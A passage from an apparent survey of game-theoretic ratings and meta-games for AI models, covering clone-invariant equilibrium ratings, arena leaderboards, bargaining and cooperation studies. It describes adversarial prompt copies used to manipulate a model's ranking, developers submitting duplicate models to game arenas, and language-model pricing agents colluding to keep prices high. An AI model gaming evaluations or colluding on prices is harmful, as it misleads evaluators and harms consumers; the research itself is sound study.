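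The starting point matters in the stag hunt, where the stag is the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it more than two-thirds of the time. From an even split, the path leads to (hare, hare). If each hunter has three identical ways to hunt the stag, equal probabilities put 75% on the stag, and the path leads to (stag, stag). With affinity entropy, the path starts with 50% on the stag in both cases and leads to (hare, hare). Copies then don't change which equilibrium is selected, but each hunter gets 2 instead of the 4 they would get at (stag, stag).

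### Adversarial copies of prompts

Liu and colleagues tested the method on arena-hard, a set of 500 prompts chosen to separate strong models. They compared 17 models that are now obsolete. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair eight times on every prompt and also came first in the ranking. The researchers then sampled prompts on which Gemini did badly against an average rival and added copies of them.

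Before the attack, the equilibrium rankings differed from Elo's by only one or two places for a few models. With 250 added copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell far in the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under both Nash and coarse correlated equilibrium ratings even with 500. When the researchers went back to Shannon entropy, the copies changed the equilibrium rankings too.

The guarantee covers only exact copies. Liu and colleagues also tried up to 1,000 near-copies, with random errors of up to 0.01 in their payoffs. The equilibrium rankings changed gradually, while Elo shifted much as before. Affinity entropy probably contributed little to the gradual change, because the near-copies count as almost entirely different prompts on the similarity scale they used. It's more likely that tiny errors barely change the equilibrium conditions. Rewording a prompt could change payoffs by far more than 0.01,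 which the experiment doesn't test.

The choice of equilibrium matters a great deal in this game, which has 80 pure equilibria. A pure equilibrium occurs whenever the king's model beats all 16 others outright on some prompt, since the king and the prompt player can't do better and the rebel loses whatever it picks. In such an equilibrium, that single prompt determines the whole ranking. The researchers also found 128 mixed equilibria that gave the models different ratings. In a simulation where players were unsure which of these mixed equilibria the others would play, the one selected by the researchers' method was the least risky. This supports the selection, but only against the mixed equilibria that their search found.

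Under coarse correlated equilibrium, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo tied for first place, but the Nash ratings separated them. Each of the three gained most from comparisons with models of its own family. Liu and colleagues speculate that developers choose which models to release partly by comparing them with their own earlier or smaller ones. They also warn that the judge may have favoured models of its own family, so the experiment is better evidence about the rating methods than about the models.

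### Deviation ratings

In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris and colleagues avoid having to select an equilibrium. For each strategy, they consider what a player would gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always playing that strategy. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, none of these gains is positive. The method makes them as negative as possible, starting with the largest:

1. Find the distributions that make the largest gain of any player as low as possible.
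2. Fix the gains that can't go below that level, and record them as the ratings of those strategies.
3. Do the same for the remaining strategies, keeping the fixed gains, until every strategy has a rating.

Each round is a linear program that settles at least one rating.

In Chicken with Aumann's payoffs, the first round gives a coin toss between the two pure equilibria. Compared with following the toss, a driver who always swerved would lose 1 in half the cases, and one who always dared would lose 2 in half the cases, so swerving is rated −0.5 and daring −1. The payoff ratings of 2022 rank daring above swerving because they rate daring by the 7 that a driver earns when told to dare. In the three-bidder auction, the only coarse correlated equilibrium has everyone bidding 0.3, so the ratings are 0 for bidding 0.3, −7.3 for 0.5 and −22.6 for 0.7.

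Marris and colleagues prove three main properties:

- **Existence.** Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so there is always a distribution with no positive gains.
- **Uniqueness.** Several distributions may solve a linear program, but they all reach the same lowest value, and the ratings come from these values.
- **Clone invariance.** A copy's gain is always equal to the original's, so it adds no new condition. Moving probability from a strategy to its copy changes nobody's gains either. The possible combinations of gains are therefore the same as before, and so are the ratings.

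The last argument also applies to mixtures. A driver who tosses a coin to decide whether to swerve or dare is rated −0.75, and adding this strategy does not change the other ratings.

Marris and colleagues say that deviation ratings equal Nash averages, apart from a constant, in two-player zero-sum games. The two can differ by more than a constant when a game has several equilibria. In the earlier example, adding a copy of X makes W and Z swap ranks under Nash averaging, but their deviation ratings are both −2.71 with or without the copy.

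The researchers applied the method to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using scores from August 2024. Two players each picked a model and received the difference between their scores, while a third picked a task and received the size of that difference. Elo ratings were almost identical to a simple average. Under deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Each was strong on a different task, such as generating code for Claude and summarizing for Gemini.

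Marris and colleagues consider it reasonable to group models that have different strengths. But a model can tie with another even if it has only a slight advantage on one task. Suppose A beats B by 10 points on one task and B beats A by 1 point on another. Deviation ratings give both models −0.58. The mediator can recommend each model on the task that suits it and choose the second task 91% of the time, so that always using A lowers a player's payoff as much as always using B. A user who has to pick one model for both tasks should usually do better with A.

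Sampling error can also make the ratings jump. If it reverses the order of the two auction payoffs that differ by 0.1, everyone bidding 0.5 becomes an equilibrium. The strictest distribution then has everyone bid 0.5 almost 99% of the time. The rating of 0.5 rises from −7.3 to −0.1, equal to the rating of 0.3, and the rating of 0.7 rises from −22.6 to −11.5. A rating can therefore be unique and unaffected by copies but still depend on a payoff difference too small to measure reliably.

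### When a copy gets lucky

These proofs treat payoffs as exact. On a real leaderboard, two identical models collect different votes, so their estimated ratings differ. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied developers who care only about how their best model ranks. They prove that with enough models and votes, such developers benefit from submitting copies of a competitive model, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes voters perfectly, because each copy is another chance to be lucky. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or 53%.

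The effect could be large on Arena because the models are so close in strength. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, one extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. Hays and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues (2025), who submitted identical copies to Arena and found that one ranked several places above the other.

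Hays and colleagues propose asking developers to rank their own models in advance. The platform then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose two copies score 1,480 and 1,500. If the developer ranked the 1,480 copy higher, both get 1,480. Otherwise, both keep their scores. The better final score is always that of the copy the developer ranked higher, so a second copy brings almost no advantage. However, a developer who misjudges its own models can lower a good one's score. A variant limits this by ignoring the developer's ranking for any two models that the votes already separate clearly.

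### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues would base rankings on voting theory instead. Each task is a voter that ranks the agents by their scores on it. The evaluator then picks a voting rule by the properties that matter most:

- **Condorcet consistency:** an agent that beats every other agent on a majority of tasks comes first.
- **Population consistency:** if two separate sets of tasks both put the same agent first, so does the combined set.
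- **Clone consistency:** adding a near-copy of an agent doesn't change the ranking.

No deterministic rule has both of the first two properties. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which have all three because they can return a probability distribution over agents. Let $M_{xy}$ be the number of tasks that favour agent $x$ over agent $y$, minus the number that favour $y$. A maximal lottery is a distribution $p$ that satisfies

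$$p^{\top}Mq\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every distribution } q$$

This is an equilibrium strategy of a zero-sum game with payoffs $M$, so the method resembles Nash averaging with vote counts in place of log-odds. To rank everyone, the evaluator removes the winners and repeats the calculation. On AgentBench, this method put GPT-4 alone in first place, whereas Nash averaging tied it with GPT-3.5-turbo.

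Votes need no common scale, which helps when one task is scored in points and another in time. But they discard margins, so a win by 1 point counts as much as a win by 10, and copied tasks count as extra votes. In the earlier benchmark with agents A, B and C, A beats each of the others on two of the three tasks. Adding the near-copy of the third task turns every comparison into a 2–2 tie, and another copy would make C the winner.

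Lanctot and colleagues defend letting repeated tasks count for more, because an evaluator who thinks a task is important should be able to give it more weight. Liu and colleagues reply that protection against copied models isn't enough when anyone can submit prompts. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of evaluation. The designers of a fixed benchmark choose its tasks deliberately and can treat them as voters. On an open platform, a thousand similar prompts may come from an attacker or from a thousand people who need the same kind of help. A rating that ignores copied prompts protects against the attacker but also discards evidence of what people need.

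Immunity to copies doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest, to predict how players would rank in 3,000 other games. Copeland's method, which ranks players by how many rivals they beat head to head, predicted best. It did significantly better than Elo, although it isn't clone-consistent.

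Some evaluators have begun to use equilibrium ratings. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the method of Liu and colleagues to rate eight language models at Werewolf, where a few players with secret roles try to deceive the rest. The ratings showed how much each role contributed to a model's result and had narrower confidence intervals than Elo, but they ranked the models in broadly the same order. *Game Arena* kept Elo-style ratings for chess.

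*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) also uses Bradley–Terry scores to rank 39 models across several games. Six other ways of combining the results gave similar rankings, and each kept at least four of the same models in the top five. When organizers choose both the models and the games, as they do here, people have less opportunity to add copies, so the simpler Bradley–Terry method may be good enough.

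## Meta-games among trained agents and language models, 2024–2026

Ratings compare finished agents, but a developer often has to choose a training method before any agent exists. The same method can produce different agents because training depends on random factors such as a neural network's initial parameters. In a negotiation game, agents from two training runs may learn different conventions for making offers, so they might fail to reach an agreement with each other.

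Li and Wellman used training algorithms as the strategies in an empirical game. Such a game is called a meta-game, and its strategies can also be language models.

### Training algorithms as strategies

Li and Wellman compared 17 algorithms, including a few simple rules of thumb. They ran each with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. The procedure then works as follows:

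1. Play every agent against every other and record the average payoffs. They used 20,000 games per pair.
2. For each algorithm, draw ten of its ten runs at random with replacement. Treat the algorithm as a mixed strategy that picks one of the drawn runs.
3. Average the recorded payoffs to get a table with one row and one column per algorithm. Find its maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium and score each algorithm against it.
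4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to see how much the scores vary.

This is the bootstrap applied to training runs. The resampling needs no new games, so they could afford a million tables.

The procedure slightly flatters algorithms whose agents bargain well only with themselves. Two developers who train separately would not get the same run, but in the resampled tables a run faces itself 19% of the time when an algorithm meets itself. (Two picks from the ten draws are the same draw a tenth of the time, and otherwise they match by chance a tenth of the time, so the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1.)

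In negotiation, one player makes the first offer and the other answers it. Each algorithm trains an agent for both roles, and a coin toss assigns the roles in the meta-game. This makes the game symmetric, but it hides whether an algorithm is strong in only one role.

They used two versions of Deal or No Deal, the game of dividing books, hats and basketballs. The first allows ten turns and has no cost of delay. The second allows thirty, but each turn carries a 12.5% chance that the talks end with nothing, and each turn of delay reduces a deal's value by 6.5%. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player. These are some of the regrets against the equilibrium:

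| Algorithm | No cost of delay | Costly delay |
|---|---|---|
| R-NaD with search | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Gumbel search | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| AlphaZero-style search | 0.092 | 0.075 |
| PSRO | 0.417 | 0.488 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.116 | 0.360 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.542 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 1.918 |
| Random moves | 4.274 | 4.161 |

R-NaD is a self-play method that earlier produced human-level play in Stratego. Fictitious co-play trains an agent to respond to partners of varying skill. Agents trained this way often reach agreement, which helps more when delay reduces payoffs. The Tough strategy always asks for as much as possible and never accepts an offer, and the Soft strategy accepts every offer.

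The same four algorithms ranked highest in both games. Averaging payoffs over opponents would have produced a different ranking. In the first game, one self-play algorithm with search had the third-highest average payoff but only the eighth-lowest regret, because part of its average came from weak opponents.

The meta-game scores an algorithm by its average run, which assumes that a developer deploys whatever agent a run produces. Developers can instead train many agents and keep the best, as Li and colleagues did when they picked five of over 100 agents to negotiate with people. An algorithm with erratic results might then be a good choice even if its average score is low.

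### Thinking before each move

Li and Wellman also used the meta-game to test whether searching ahead during play helps an agent. Before each move, the searching agent uses the offers so far to work out which private values the other player might have, assuming that player has been following the agent's own trained policy. It then simulates how the negotiation might continue after each possible move, repeatedly drops the less promising moves, and spends the rest of its 200 simulations on those that remain.

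They compared five trained policies with and without search:

| Policy | No delay cost: without search | With search | Costly delay: without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Independent self-play | 0.766 | 0.480 | 0.749 | 0.450 |
| Self-play with shared networks | 0.721 | 0.354 | 1.135 | 0.729 |
| Trained with Gumbel search | 0.575 | 0.010 | 0.294 | 0.005 |
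| Trained with AlphaZero-style search | 0.843 | 0.092 | 0.412 | 0.075 |

Search reduced regret in all ten comparisons, and it helped most when the agent had also trained with it. This is strong evidence that search helps in these games, but search takes extra computation. Although the algorithms had roughly equal training, a searching agent also used 200 simulations for every move. The game is also small enough for the agent to calculate exactly how likely each set of private values is. In larger games, it would have to approximate these probabilities.

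### Language models that bargain

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues brought language models into the same framework in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. Nine of the strategies each combined a language model with a prompt that described the bargaining game. The others were simple heuristics and agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents negotiated how to divide a set of items that they valued differently.

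The researchers estimated a meta-game from the negotiations, found its equilibria and used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the agents' scores. They measured regret, welfare (the total payoff) and envy-freeness (neither side prefers the other's share).

Welfare and envy-freeness can conflict. Suppose Ann values a book at 9 and a hat at 1, while Bob values them at 6 and 4. Welfare is highest, at 13, if Ann gets the book and Bob gets the hat. But Bob would rather have the book, so he envies Ann.

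OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid "tough" strategy exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest. The test with the tough strategy is still useful because an agent that gives in to unreasonable demands can score very well against reasonable opponents. Tough had high regret in Li and Wellman's games, so few developers would want to deploy it, but including it among the opponents shows which agents give in.

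A larger study, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, covers more than 30 models and over 5,000 negotiations about dividing items, agreeing treaties and setting budgets. More capable agents increased the total gains from a deal, but they also took more from weaker opponents. For example, if a stronger agent raises the total from 10 to 12 but takes 8 of it, an opponent who used to get 5 now gets 4. Giving models more computation for reasoning did not reliably improve their bargaining, whereas search did in Li and Wellman's experiments, possibly because the search simulated the actual game and a language model's extra reasoning may not.

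### When pricing algorithms collude

A meta-game can also test whether companies would choose algorithms that harm consumers. Earlier experiments had found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. But in the best-known experiment, by Calvano and colleagues, learning to do so took about 1.5 million rounds, and both sellers used the same algorithm with the same settings. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked whether collusion would survive if each seller picked its algorithm in its own interest and then competed against an unfamiliar rival for a limited time.

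In their meta-game, a strategy combines a type of pretrained pricing policy with a rule for adapting it during play. The types differ in how well a policy colludes with its training partner and how it fares against a rival that best-responds to it. The researchers also avoided pairing a policy with itself or its training partner. They measured collusion by

$$\text{CoI}=\frac{\bar r-\bar r^N}{\bar r^M-\bar r^N}$$

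where $\bar r$ is the sellers' average profit, $\bar r^N$ is their profit under competition and $\bar r^M$ is their profit if they set prices together like a monopolist. The index is 0% under full competition and 100% under full collusion.

They first tested Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. The sellers had equal costs and played 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every fifteen minutes. The index was about 70% in the pure equilibrium and about 50% in the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Both involve substantial collusion, but a regulator's estimate of the harm would depend on which equilibrium the analyst selected.

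When one seller had lower costs, collusion largely disappeared, because that seller did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 76% with a larger cost difference, but they gave both sellers the same settings. The conclusion changed when each seller could choose its own strategy.

The result also depends on which algorithms are in the table. A second algorithm, UCB, tends to try prices it has rarely used. When the table contained only UCB strategies, collusion was stronger than under Q-learning. But when the researchers added an untrained Q-learner, it became part of the equilibrium, even though most other Q-learning strategies dominate it.

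For language models, they used GPT-5 mini and varied two things: the instruction in the prompt and the record of earlier play that the model could read. Sellers could choose among four prices, from slightly below the competitive price up to the monopoly price, and payoffs came from 50 rounds. The last two columns give each strategy's average profit against all six, on the scale of the index, and its probability in the maximum-entropy equilibrium:

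| Instruction | Earlier play against | Average | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the rival's strategy and respond to it | Tit-for-tat | 37% | 0.44 |
| None | A robustly collusive Q-learner | 26% | 0.56 |
| Earn well even against a best-responding rival | A robustly collusive Q-learner | 15% | 0 |
| Predict the rival's strategy and respond to it | The same language model | 15% | 0 |
| None | None | 11% | 0 |
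| Earn well even against a best-responding rival | The same language model | 11% | 0 |

(Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move.)

The first two strategies are the only pure equilibria, and both are collusive. Each earns close to the monopoly profit against itself and against the other. The choice between the two equilibria therefore matters little to sellers or customers, although customers do much worse under either than under competition.

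The evidence that language models would collude on their own is much weaker. Both equilibrium strategies included a record of play against a partner that rewards cooperation. With no record and no special instruction, GPT-5 mini charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices. The instruction also mattered, since the second and third strategies included the same kind of record but only the second was robustly collusive. An earlier study found collusion with a similar prompt and no record, but Luo and colleagues could not replicate it because its models were no longer available.

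### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where each player is tempted to benefit at the others' expense. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without help cooperating, the newer models almost always defected, and only the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated.

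The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. The prisoner's dilemma shows how they work:

- Under repetition, the same two players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. If both cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever, a player who keeps cooperating expects 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 in total. One who defects at once expects 3 + 0.8 × 1/(1 − 0.8) = 7.
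- Under reputation, partners change every round, but each player can see how the new partner behaved before. One version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Under mediation, players can let a mediator move for them. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating then earns 2 instead of 1 against a player who delegates, and as much as defecting against anyone else.
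- Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the other player 2, defecting always earns 1 and cooperating always earns 2.

The language models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which proposal to use. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, and players can reject a proposed contract, so the theory doesn't determine which outcome to expect.

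The table below gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The second column comes from replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more gain users:

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
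| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Partners change every round under reputation, so the results don't fit into a meta-game and there is no second figure. The fuller record seemed to reduce cooperation, but the margins of error overlap.

Mediation and contracts worked well even in a mixed population, but repetition worked well only after the less cooperative or less competent models had lost users. The ranking of models changed as the population changed. With contracts in the public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a common pot, a small Qwen model started with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest. Across the games with contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 at first, more than the payoff from full cooperation, so it must have gained at other models' expense. Its average later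 fell to 1.00.

### Attitudes under selection

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, extended earlier work by Willis and colleagues to four newer models, testing which attitude spreads when all the strategies come from the same model. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into computer programs, which played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The study then used the payoffs to simulate a Moran process in a population of twelve agents. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces another agent, until all twelve have the same attitude.

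When the three attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative one took over most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. This is weaker evidence of a cooperative bias than it seems, because the neutral strategies were often near-copies of the cooperative ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default prompt, cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other 99% of the time, and each of the two attitudes took over in 49% of runs, so which came first was almost random. The aggressive attitude's results are more informative. It took over in only 2% of those runs, and in at most 27% for any combination, compared with the third expected by chance.

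Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome. But prompts made a similar difference. These are the shares of runs that ended with only aggressive agents when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive:

| Model | Default prompt | Game disguised as a real situation | Model revises its own strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
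| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

The models differ by 24 to 34 percentage points when given the same prompt, and changing the prompt for a single model makes a difference of 24 to 47 points.

Random errors also affected which agents took over. When each action had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs from the same start. The average was 64.5%, close to the 67% expected if attitude made no difference to payoffs. The highest figure, 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was only 10 percentage points above that baseline.

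Provider rankings also vary between studies. Zúñiga Bolívar found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four models, but cites a study of older models in a different game that ranked Claude first and GPT last. Another study he cites, which used hundreds of agents and a different selection process, found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

### Do people choose models strategically?

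An equilibrium of a meta-game predicts which models people will use only if they choose models for their payoffs in that game, can learn those payoffs, and are free to switch. A company that buys pricing software might come close to meeting these conditions, since it can measure its profits and try another product. Someone who picked a chatbot for help with writing and occasionally uses it to haggle over a used car does not come close, and probably doesn't know which model the seller uses.

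None of these experiments measured how people choose models. Tewolde and colleagues assume that users move towards models that perform better. When the game is repeated, payoffs are 59% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation if all six models stay equally common, but 99% if users keep switching to whichever model earns more. The 59% figure is the safer guide to a market where people rarely switch. Even where they do switch, new models may arrive before the mix of models settles.

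*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare language models with human subjects in strategic games. The models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than the people. These results suggest that the people choosing models in a meta-game may not play close to equilibrium even if the models do, although the studies did not examine that choice.

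*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a setting where people follow the advice of a few AI providers, and each provider wants its own clients to do well on average. The real players may then be the providers rather than the users. Something similar already happens in online advertising, where one platform may bid for several advertisers who want the same slot.

In their example, clients meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. If each client chose independently, all of them would defect. Instead, one provider advises 90% of clients and another advises the remaining 10%. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them to cooperate, and they average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. If it told them to defect, they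 would get −4. The small provider tells its clients to defect, and they average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

Market shares are fixed in this equilibrium. The small provider's clients do much better, so clients who noticed would have a reason to switch, and cooperation would become harder to sustain as the large provider shrank. A full analysis would have to include both what providers advise and how clients choose a provider.

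Repeated interaction makes outcomes even harder to predict. Shaki and colleagues prove that if providers care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. These outcomes include cooperation between all clients and many less attractive ones, and the theorem does not establish which is more likely.
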